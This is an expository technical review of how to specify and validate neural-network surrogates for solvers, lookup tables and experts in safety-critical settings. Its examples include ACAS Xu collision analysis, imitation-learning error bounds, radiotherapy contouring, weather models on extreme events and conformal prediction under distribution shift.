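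The FDA's 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, bases the amount of evidence needed on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model that supports a laboratory test therefore needs less validation than one that replaces the test. But the guidance is for models based on physics or other first principles and excludes standalone machine learning models. It covers a flow solver for coronary arteries, but not a standalone network trained to reproduce that solver. The older rule for coronary simulation software does not distinguish between these two kinds of model.

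The EU AI Act, a law in force since August 2024, applies across industries. The systems it classes as high-risk include safety components of products that already need an outside assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices and machines, and safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. These duties again combine evidence about the development process with evidence about the resulting system.

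Most of these EU AI Act duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For aviation, EASA instead writes the Act's requirements into aviation rules, and NPA 2025-07 is the first step.

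It will not always be obvious whether a surrogate is a safety component. The Act's explanatory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself, but that the infrastructure can function without. A surrogate that determines when to disconnect an overloaded line is probably a safety component, while one that proposes low-cost power schedules probably isn't, even if both imitate the same power-flow solver.

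## Is agreement with the solver or expert the right requirement?

An authority that has approved a solver or a table must decide what to require of a network that replaces it. The simplest requirement is that the network's answers match those of the original within a stated tolerance. The network then inherits the approval, and nobody has to repeat the years of testing behind the original. Some object that the authority approved an aircraft or a treatment of which the original was only a part, so the test should be how the aircraft flies or how the treatment turns out with the network in place.

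Agreement is a practical requirement because a supplier can measure it without access to the aircraft. It also tests the component against decisions in the reference that nobody wrote down as requirements. For example, the ACAS Xu table covers 120 million situations, but the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex describe only a few of them.

A network can match its reference and still be wrong. The Siemens network for coronary arteries matched its flow solver almost perfectly but misclassified about one narrowing in six. Under a strict agreement rule, improvements on the reference would also count as errors. Julian and colleagues found that their compressed network beat the ACAS Xu table on most of their simulated measures of safety and efficiency, which they attribute to the network varying smoothly where the table has jumps.

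### Collisions in a compressed system

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) tests the whole system by checking whether an aircraft can collide while following advice from the early set of 45 networks that Katz and colleagues had studied.

Most earlier proofs about these networks were open-loop, meaning that they covered a single advisory. But a series of reasonable advisories can still end in a collision. A closed-loop analysis also includes the aircraft. The network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns for a second, and the network gives another advisory for the new situation.

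Bak and Tran made this analysis manageable in two ways. The first was state quantization, which rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. The network can then receive only a finite number of different inputs, so a program can simply run it on each one. This works for a network of any size or design. The second was backward reachability, which starts from the collisions and works back in time. Collisions make up a small part of all possible situations, so there is less to search. The program does the following:

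1. Divide all possible collisions into small boxes of positions, speeds and headings. The coarsest grid gave 1,267,200 boxes, counting the different previous advisories and whether the aircraft were also closing vertically.
2. For each box, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The turn rate is fixed during that second, so this takes one matrix multiplication.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states in that earlier region. Discard any state where they would have given a different advisory.
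4. Repeat with the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter can end in that box. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range, the program has found a complete path to a collision.

Here a collision means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. When the program found one, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay had no collision, they made the grid finer and searched again.

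Their assumptions favoured the networks. The other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory exactly and at once. A proof of safety under these assumptions is little evidence of safety in real flights, where pilots hesitate and other aircraft turn. But a collision under them is strong evidence against the networks, because a noisy sensor or a slow response can't have caused it.

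On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred without rounding. In one encounter, a fast aircraft approaches a slow drone from beyond the system's range. The network orders a turn as soon as the aircraft comes within range, but the drone is too slow to avoid it. In another, the drone is already leaving the path of an aircraft behind it, and the network turns it back into that path. A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the measured angle to the other aircraft jumps from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause.

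Random testing would have found few of these cases. In simulations at constant altitude, with speeds and directions drawn evenly from the whole operating range, about one encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the rate was about one in 21 million. The fastest drone in the simulated constant-altitude collisions flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882 feet per second.

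Bak and Tran could prove safety under narrower conditions. They proved it for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound, with the other aircraft flying at any speed in the operating range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The same approach failed for drones flying at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they found a real collision at 964. They also proved safety, in about a minute, for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the other aircraft. Both proofs apply only if the aircraft's software also rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran checked the separation only once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. They say the method could be extended to continuous time.

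The result shows that this prototype can cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened. It doesn't show that compressing the table caused the fault, because Bak and Tran analyzed only the networks. In the first encounter, a perfect copy of a table with the same range would presumably also have acted too late. The result also doesn't show that fielded collision-avoidance systems have these faults. The table-based design described by Julian and colleagues, for example, averages the scores over several estimates of the aircraft's position, a step that Bak and Tran's model leaves out.

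This evidence raises problems for both views. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the networks and the table had almost the same rate of near collisions, so a comparison of average risk would have accepted networks of this kind. A requirement of "no collisions" is also impossible to meet, because no advice can save a slow drone from a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it.

### How errors grow in a loop

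When a network runs inside a loop, its mistakes change its later inputs. Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples near the edge. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge, where the network has had little training and is likely to make a larger error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1. Then

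learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + εT²

In T steps the learner makes about εT mistakes that aren't caused by earlier ones. In the worst case, each one spoils all the steps that follow, up to T of them, for a total of about εT² mistakes. Some problems do behave this way. In one example, a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own prediction of the item before, so one mistake makes the later predictions wrong until another mistake cancels it. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes is 4.7, compared with 0.1 if the program always received the correct previous item.

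The bound is a worst case, and the loss is much smaller if the system can recover from a mistake. If engineers measure ε on a test set of the expert's own situations, they miss the situations that the learner's mistakes create.

Ross and colleagues therefore train the learner on situations it reaches itself, with a method called DAgger. They first train it on recordings of the expert. They then let it run the system, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reached, add those answers to the training data and train again. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the successive learners reached during training. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If the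 expert can't recover, u may be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than for training on the recordings alone.

DAgger requires the expert to say what it would do in states that the learned component reaches. This is often practical for a surrogate because the expert is a program. A table can answer almost instantly, and a solver can answer with more runs. In one DAgger experiment, the expert was a near-optimal planner that played Super Mario Bros. A human driver would find it harder to say how to steer out of a position that the driver would never have got into.

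The choice of training loss also matters. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that training with a logarithmic loss can remove the dependence on T when the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the learner picks from a list, such as the five ACAS Xu advisories. Its bound on how far the learner's complete runs differ from the expert's shrinks as the number of recorded runs grows.

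### How much error a stable loop can absorb

Control engineers reply that feedback exists to correct small disturbances, including a network's error. Suppose the system removes 10% of any deviation at each step, while the network's error adds at most 0.01. A deviation that starts at zero can then never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If the system instead amplifies deviations by 10% at each step, the same error can produce a deviation of 11.6 after 50 steps.

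Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, turn this reply into a requirement for a network that replaces a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimization problem at every step. They first redesign the controller so that it tolerates any error up to η in its input to the system. The network then has to satisfy

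|network's input − controller's input| ≤ η

in every state that the system visits. If it does, the system stays within its limits and settles into a small region around its target. The redesign needs an η that satisfies

η ≤ (1/λ) √(δ/c)

Here λ is the farthest that one unit of input error can move the system in one step, and √(δ/c) is a deviation from which a known correction can bring the system back. Other conditions in the design may require a smaller η.

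They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor held at an unstable operating point. The allowed error was 0.0051 on a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2, about 0.25% of the range. They trained the network on 1.6 million solved examples, then let it control the reactor from 34,980 random starting states and compared it with the original controller at every step. Its error stayed within the allowed 0.0051 for the whole run in 99.87% of cases. They concluded, with 99% confidence, that the reactor is stable and stays within its limits from at least 99% of starting states. The network took 3 ms per decision, and the original controller took 710 ms.

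This tolerance is well justified because it comes from the loop. The test also uses the states that the network itself produces, which avoids the problem with the expert's recordings. But the guarantee still allows failure from one in a hundred starting states. It also makes the controller more cautious, because the formula shrinks the permitted range of states by about 27% at the end of each 180-step plan to leave room for the network's errors.

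Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, try to remove the one in a hundred. If neither the controller nor the network can change faster than a known rate, a small error at one training point limits the error nearby. With rates L₁ and L₂, a tolerance of ε and an error of at most ε₀ at the training points, every state must lie within

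(ε − ε₀)/(L₁ + L₂)

of a training point. For a reactor with four state variables, this distance was 0.04/6.65 = 0.006, and covering the region took 6.4 million solved examples. Halving the distance would take about 16 times as many. In 16,000 test decisions, the largest error was 0.0009, far below the tolerance of 0.05.

Alsmeier and colleagues could bound the network's rate of change from its weights, but their certificate also relies on the controller's rate, which they estimated by sampling 10,000 points. If the controller changes faster somewhere between those points, the error bound may be false there. The argument also needs each state to have a nearby training point in the same smooth region of the controller, which close spacing alone doesn't ensure.

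Even in a stable system, a small error on the expert's recordings doesn't guarantee a small error when the learner is in control. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct systems that are stable both on their own and under the expert's control. A smooth, deterministic learner trained only on the expert's recordings can still have an error that grows exponentially with the number of steps, because the recordings fit two different systems and copying the expert in one of them destabilizes the other. In one simulation, leaving the controls at zero eventually worked better than any learned controller.

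This is consistent with the work of Hertneck and colleagues, who know the system's equations and test the network's error wherever the network takes the system. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the learner doesn't know the equations, and measure its accuracy only on the expert's path. They also find ways to reduce the problem, such as recording more varied demonstrations or having the network commit to several actions at a time.

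### When the experts disagree

A solver gives the same answer every time, but two specialists may not. Before radiotherapy, for example, doctors outline the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan, and a program uses the outlines to plan the dose. Networks now draw many of these outlines. Researchers compare two outlines, A and B, with the Dice coefficient,

2 × (volume shared by A and B) / (volume of A + volume of B)

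which is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap.

How well doctors agree depends on the organ. In *Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment*, the agreement coefficient between doctors was 0.96 for the bladder, 0.85 for the prostate and 0.59 for the penile bulb. Requiring a network to match an expert with a score of 0.9 would therefore be easy to justify for the bladder, but for the penile bulb it would mean copying one doctor's habits.

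Doctors agree more when they start from a network's outline. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* reports that the agreement score between two oncologists rose from 0.78 to 0.89 for the treatment target in 15 patients. A systematic review, *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, also found less disagreement when doctors used such software, though the benefit was limited in complex anatomy. But two doctors who correct the same draft tend to agree even where the draft is wrong, so their agreement can't show that the network is accurate. Outlines drawn this way are also a poor test set for the next network.

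The outlines matter because the dose depends on them, and a good agreement score doesn't guarantee the right dose. In *A combined automatic organ at risk contouring and synthetic Computed Tomography solution*, the average scores between the network's outlines and manual ones ranged from 0.38 to 0.93, depending on the organ. For prostate patients, most average differences in dose were still within 1 gray, the unit of absorbed dose. The bowel was an exception, with a score of 0.91 but an average difference of more than 2 gray in near-maximum dose. This difference depended strongly on how far down the outline extended. A small error where the dose changes steeply can matter a great deal, even though a larger error where the dose is low and uniform may have no effect.

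Evidence on how well geometric agreement predicts the dose is mixed. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* cites a study of 20 patients in which geometric measures had little or no correlation with dose differences for most healthy organs. *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy* found moderate correlations, from 0.46 to 0.63, between geometric agreement for the target and how closely the dose fitted it.

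Outlining errors can change a decision when the dose is near a limit. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* checked the same plans against dose limits using manual outlines and the network's outlines. Some plans that met the limits with the manual outlines appeared to break them with the network's, in five cases for the bladder and seven for the rectum. These errors mostly cause extra work. The opposite error is dangerous, and it occurred in one case, where using the network's outline underestimated the rectal dose by 4.25 gray and made a plan that broke the limit appear to meet it.

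A network also shouldn't have to do much better than people if its errors are similar to theirs. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, which covered 20 patients with head and neck cancer, the maximum dose to the brainstem differed from the reference by an average of 2.45 gray with manual outlines and 2.99 gray with the network's. The gap between the two averages was smaller than the spread between patients. Dose is only a substitute for the patient's outcome, but it is a much closer one than the overlap of two outlines.

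Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* attributes most of the inconsistencies it reports to different definitions of where an organ begins and ends. A written rule can settle these differences in definition, which more training can't do.

Even a network that is right about every weld will disagree with the car factory's inspectors if they disagree with each other. If two inspectors disagree on 6% of welds, the network must disagree with one of them on each of those welds, so its average disagreement with the two is at least 3%. The factory can avoid this limit by cutting some welds open and checking the network against what it finds.

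### Students that don't match their teachers

A large teacher network can label as many examples as an engineer wants, and always gives the same answer to the same input. Yet Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that student networks trained to copy a teacher often differ from it by a surprising amount, even when they are large enough to match it exactly. Stanton and colleagues attribute much of this to the difficulty of the training itself. They also found that a closer match doesn't always make the student more accurate on new data. If the student only has to be accurate, an engineer should therefore measure its accuracy directly. The match matters when the safety case relies on evidence about the teacher.

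A high overall match can also hide errors in rare cases. The large network that Julian and colleagues trained differed from its table at only 2% of points, but it failed to reproduce 6–10% of the turn advisories. The turn advisories, which are the ones that prevent collisions, can therefore make up at most about a third of the points. A student could get a rarer category wrong every time with almost no effect on the overall figure.

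Engineers also have to choose which output should match. Julian and colleagues wanted their network to reproduce the advisory scores as well as pick the best advisory, because the system combines scores when the aircraft's position is uncertain or several aircraft are nearby. Two networks that always pick the same advisory for a single known position could still give different advice in those situations.

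Another option is to choose a student that is easy to verify. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the distance is below 5,000 feet, and gives an answer at the end of each branch, so a program can analyze it much more easily than a network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, which extracts such a tree from a trained network. It works like DAgger, with the network as the expert, but gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do the most harm. They proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. These proofs are about how the trees perform in those tasks, so they hold whether or not the trees match the networks.

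Trees aren't always a practical replacement. For the ACAS Xu table, Julian and colleagues found that trees of up to 100 MB chose the wrong advisory at more than 6% of points, while their network took 2.4 MB.

### Writing the requirement

Agreement with a validated solver can be enough when an answer is used once and then discarded, provided the tolerance is based on the decision the answer supports. For example, if a stress estimate can be off by at most 5% in total, and the solver and its equations already account for 3%, the network can differ from the solver by at most 2%. Even 2% may be too much when the stress is close to its allowed limit.

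In a control loop, the requirement should limit the network's error in every state the system can reach with the network in control, and the limit should come from an analysis of the loop. The supplier can then test the network against that limit without access to the whole system, and the system's designers are responsible for showing that the limit is small enough.

A collision-avoidance network needs at least two system-level requirements. One could be that near collisions in realistic encounters are no more frequent with the network than with the table. The other could be that, within a given range of speeds and distances, the network's advice never causes a near collision that flying straight on would have avoided. The tail chase that Bak and Tran found would violate the second even if the average risk were very low.

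For a network that replaces experts, the requirement should refer to a measured result wherever one exists, such as the dose to an organ or the strength of a weld that someone has cut open. Where none exists, the requirement can be that the network differs from a panel of experts no more than the experts differ from one another, after they have agreed on written rules for unclear cases. For a distilled network, the requirement should list the rare cases that matter and set a separate limit for each, because the network can meet an overall rate of agreement while getting all of them wrong.

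## Do the guarantees hold outside the training conditions?

A guarantee that limits near collisions in realistic encounters depends on which encounters are realistic, and that can change after approval. Operators may fly drones in new places, or a summer may be hotter than any on record. Such changes affect each kind of guarantee differently.

Statistical bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test or calibration cases. Suppose a conformal interval for braking distance misses the true distance in 2% of landings on dry runways and 32% of landings on wet ones. If 90% of the calibration landings were on dry runways, the overall miss rate is 5%. If the aircraft then moves to a region where half the landings are on wet runways, the miss rate rises to 17%, even though the network has not changed and the calibration data included both kinds of runway.

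A proof over a region of inputs doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds after the move if the region includes wet runways. It establishes nothing about inputs outside the region. An error bound that a checker computes from the equations for each answer doesn't depend on how often inputs occur or on whether they fall in a proven region. But it can become too wide to be useful, as some of Dovelos's proven intervals did outside the training range.

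### Removing the strongest storms

Weather forecasting offers unusually extensive evidence on this question. Numerical weather models solve the equations of the atmosphere, and learned models now run beside them or in their place. Most of these learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a numerical model, so their reference data come partly from a solver and partly from measurements.

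Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network that had seen only weak cyclones could forecast strong ones. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so they removed every training example with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which roughly removes cyclones of Category 3 and above. They trained FourCastNet, a weather network, on the rest. Because this left out a quarter of the data, they also trained a version with a random quarter removed but all the strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times from different random starts.

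The test set contained 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, with 51 slightly different starting states for each. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from networks whose training data included strong cyclones correctly showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa. In all 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, it stayed above 980 hPa. Across the 20 storms, the cyclones forecast by these networks almost stopped strengthening near the highest intensity in the training data. When the starting storm was already stronger than that, the networks predicted that it would weaken.

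An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Their forecasts for Lee also looked plausible, since they showed a moderate Category 3 storm.

The networks did much better when their training data included strong cyclones from another ocean. Networks trained without the western Pacific's strong storms still forecast pressures below 970 hPa for many storms there, and for 3 of 13 storms they did about as well as networks trained on all the data.

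*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in real forecasts. In April 2024, 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, while the maximum in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, but a third, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm. The training data contained storms of the same type with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the evidence suggests that the models learned from those. This evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment, because retraining these models from scratch would have taken too much computing.

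So it matters more whether the training data include similar physics than whether they include the same place. This helps people who build surrogates, because they can use a solver to generate extreme cases that have never occurred. Weather researchers are starting to do something similar. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a weather model and obtained a storm with a path like Hurricane Sandy's and a pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest using such storms as training data.

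### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked at real records instead of removing data. They counted a value as a record if it was beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution numerical model of the European weather centre ECMWF.

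Across all 2020 weather, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, although Pangu-Weather was worse on temperature. On record-breaking events, HRES was better at almost every forecast length, and its advantage was largest in short forecasts. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the local training maximum.

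Two preprints from October 2026 dispute this interpretation. The three learned models each give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 °C. The forecast with the smallest mean squared error is 40 °C, which is 2 degrees too low if the record is broken and 2 degrees too high if it isn't. A study of record days alone would therefore find a large bias even in an ideal forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that this bias can also grow as the selected events become more extreme. HRES has less of this bias because it simulates one possible outcome instead of the average.

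Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record, and HRES was still better. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing only the data used as the truth can reverse the rankings for 2020.

An ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes, avoids the problem with averages. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's numerical one on heat records in 2022. They also corrected the numerical ensemble with a standard statistical method, as weather services often do. The first row of the table uses the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if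 the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't.

| | Numerical | Numerical, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records per predicted record, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | about 0.97 |

These results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contained 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. The table uses the operational analysis, on which both learned ensembles had trained. The results against ERA5 were mixed. The learned ensembles did better again when checked against 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of records were above all of their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the uncorrected numerical ensemble. Wessel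 and colleagues studied one variable in one year, and they don't rule out that learned models have trouble extrapolating.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on events increasingly far beyond the record. For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage over the numerical ensemble grew, partly because the numerical ensemble predicted extreme records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank for more extreme records and longer forecasts.

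The objection about averages doesn't explain the failures on Hurricane Lee, because Sun and colleagues compared networks that make the same kind of forecast for the same storms and differ only in their training data. The heat and cyclone results are compatible, because a network may handle a day slightly hotter than any before it and still fail on a class of storm absent from its training data.

Learned models now forecast cyclones in general better than numerical models do in several respects. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted wind speed better than a specialized regional model. It has run live since June 2025, and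 forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it alongside numerical models. Adding it to the forecast averages they rely on reduced position errors by 28% and wind-speed errors by 6%, though the numerical models still contributed useful information about wind speed.

The training on cyclone records probably matters. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, a general weather model from the same developers. It predicted storm positions better than the numerical ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. Rare paths can also be a problem. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than numerical models overall but did poorly on sudden turns.

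### An optimizer finds the surrogate's mistakes

In design work, an optimizer chooses the surrogate's inputs, and it favours designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. Suppose a surrogate scores 10,000 equally good wing shapes, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2%. The largest of 10,000 such errors averages 3.85 standard deviations, so the top-scoring shape looks about 7.7% better than it is, on average. With a million shapes, it looks about 9.7% better.

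A conformal interval doesn't prevent this. A 95% interval would extend 3.9% on either side of each score, and the error for the winning shape is about twice that. The interval is still correct for 95% of the shapes, but the optimizer has picked one of the other 5%. This happens even if all the shapes come from the calibration distribution.

The search is still worthwhile if the shapes differ in true quality. If that quality also has a standard deviation of 2%, the winner looks 10.9% better than the average shape but is actually about 5.4% better.

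Real errors are not independent, because a surrogate makes similar errors on similar shapes, and this reduces the effect. But an optimizer can also leave the training range, where errors may be far larger than 2%. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on chip inductor design, calls the result an "optimization illusion". The surrogate is accurate on held-out designs and predicts that the optimizer's design meets the target, but the field solver shows that it doesn't.

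We can see why from a formula in *Deep Generative Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (2025). Let F(a) be the true response of design a, S(a) the surrogate's prediction, Δ(a) = F(a) − S(a) the surrogate's error, and u the response that the engineer wants. Then

‖F(a) − u‖² = ‖S(a) − u‖² + 2⟨S(a) − u, Δ(a)⟩ + ‖Δ(a)‖²

If the optimizer succeeds completely, S(a) equals u and the first two terms on the right are zero. The design then misses the target by exactly the surrogate's error at that design. The average error on a test set doesn't limit the error at a single design. The paper reports an extremely large error in an experiment that optimized designs this way.

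The same can happen when a second network proposes the designs. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) trains a network to propose laser pulses and uses a surrogate to score them. It warns that training may lead the network to propose pulses that score well only because the surrogate is wrong about them, and adds penalties to filter out implausible pulses.

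Venzke and colleagues searched power-grid networks for violations and found some up to ten times as large as those in the data. An ordinary optimizer would probably find smaller ones, because it doesn't look for violations directly.

The standard remedy is to run the solver again at the points the optimizer chooses:

1. Let the optimizer find the designs that score best on the surrogate.
2. Run the solver on those designs.
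3. Add the results to the training data and retrain the surrogate.
4. Repeat until the surrogate and the solver agree on the best designs.

The engineer can then rely on the solver's result for the final design, because that result doesn't contain the surrogate's error. But the solver also has errors, and after many rounds the optimizer may select a design that looks good only because the mesh is too coarse. The procedure can also miss good designs whose performance the surrogate underestimates.

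### Range limits, detectors and ensembles

An engineer can switch from the network to the fallback whenever any input is outside its range in the training data. If someone has proved a property over those ranges, the proof then applies to every input that the network is used on. But a combination of inputs can be new even when each input is within its range. In the Dubai storm, the wind and the humidity were each within their local training ranges, but such a strong wind from the south had never carried such moist air there.

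Range limits also reject ordinary inputs. Suppose a network has 216 independent inputs, as many as the Airbus stress networks, and 1,500 training examples. There is then a 25% chance that a new case from the same distribution has at least one input outside its training range. Real loads vary together, which lowers this figure.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs evaluates the combination of input values, for example by measuring its distance to the nearest training examples. The engineer can use held-out cases to set the detector's threshold so that it rejects, on average, at most 1% of familiar inputs. There is no guarantee of what share of unfamiliar inputs it will reject, because inputs can be unfamiliar in unlimited ways.

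An unfamiliar input also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. A detector that compared wind and humidity with past combinations around Dubai would probably have flagged the storm and rejected two good forecasts along with FuXi's poor one. Accepting an input that leads to a wrong forecast is more dangerous. Sun and colleagues started some of their forecasts a day before each cyclone reached the 988 hPa limit, and the networks trained without strong cyclones still failed. A detector based on storm strength would have accepted those starting states. It would also have detected little wrong with the forecasts, because the predicted storms barely passed the limit.

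Another possible warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble of networks trained from different random starts, which may mean that they handle the input badly. Agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right, because they may all have lacked the same examples in training. All 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee, for example, were far too weak. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned models they tested tended to make errors on the same events, even though their designs differed. But the heat records of 2022 show that a well-trained ensemble can give reliable probabilities somewhat beyond the historical range.

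### Reweighting for a known change

An engineer who knows how conditions have changed can adjust a conformal interval to match. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a method that gives each calibration case a weight,

w(x) = how common x is in service / how common x was in calibration

In the runway example, a dry landing gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a wet one 0.5/0.1 = 5. An ordinary 95% interval uses an error that 95% of the calibration cases don't exceed. The weighted interval uses an error that cases with 95% of the total weight don't exceed. The total includes the new case, whose unknown error is treated as infinite. A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) guarantees that these intervals again cover at least 95% of cases, on average over the new conditions.

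The adjustment makes the calibration data less informative. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For 900 dry and 100 wet landings, this gives 360 instead of 1,000. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that coverage then varies more than it would with the same number of cases and no shift.

If an input is much more common in service than in calibration, the interval becomes infinite. According to *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), this happens when the calibration cases have less than 1 − α of the total weight, which is 95% here. The weights of the 1,000 landings add up to 1,000, so any new case with a weight above about 53 would get an infinite interval. An infinite interval is useless as an estimate, but it does signal that the system should use its fallback.

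*KMM-CP* (2026) states two conditions for reweighting. The relation between inputs and outputs must stay the same, and the calibration data must cover every kind of input that occurs in service. A surrogate for a solver usually meets the first condition, since the solver gives the same answer to the same input. Because of the second, reweighting can't help with extrapolation. It could not have corrected Dovelos's conformal intervals outside the training range, where there were no calibration cases. Reweighting also requires known or estimated weights, and the guarantee may fail if they are wrong.

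### Why data alone can't guarantee one answer

The guarantee that an engineer would most like to have is one for each individual input:

P(the interval contains the reference's answer, given input x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that, without assumptions about the distribution of the data, no method can guarantee that its prediction intervals contain the true value at the stated rate for every individual input. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), a method that claims this guarantee for every possible distribution has to give trivial intervals when the inputs are continuous, meaning intervals too wide to be informative.

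Suppose an engineer has 1,000 solver runs and wants an interval for the solver's answer at an input x that isn't among them. A different solver could give the same answers in all 1,000 runs but completely different answers in a tiny region around x. The method receives the same data in both cases, so it has to report the same interval. To contain the correct answer for every solver that fits the data, that interval would have to contain every possible answer.

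The result means that calibration data alone can't justify a claim such as "for this patient, the interval contains the true value with 95% probability", however good the network is and however many calibration cases there are. The result still allows 95% coverage for groups of patients, or for each input when there are only a few possible inputs and enough calibration cases for each.

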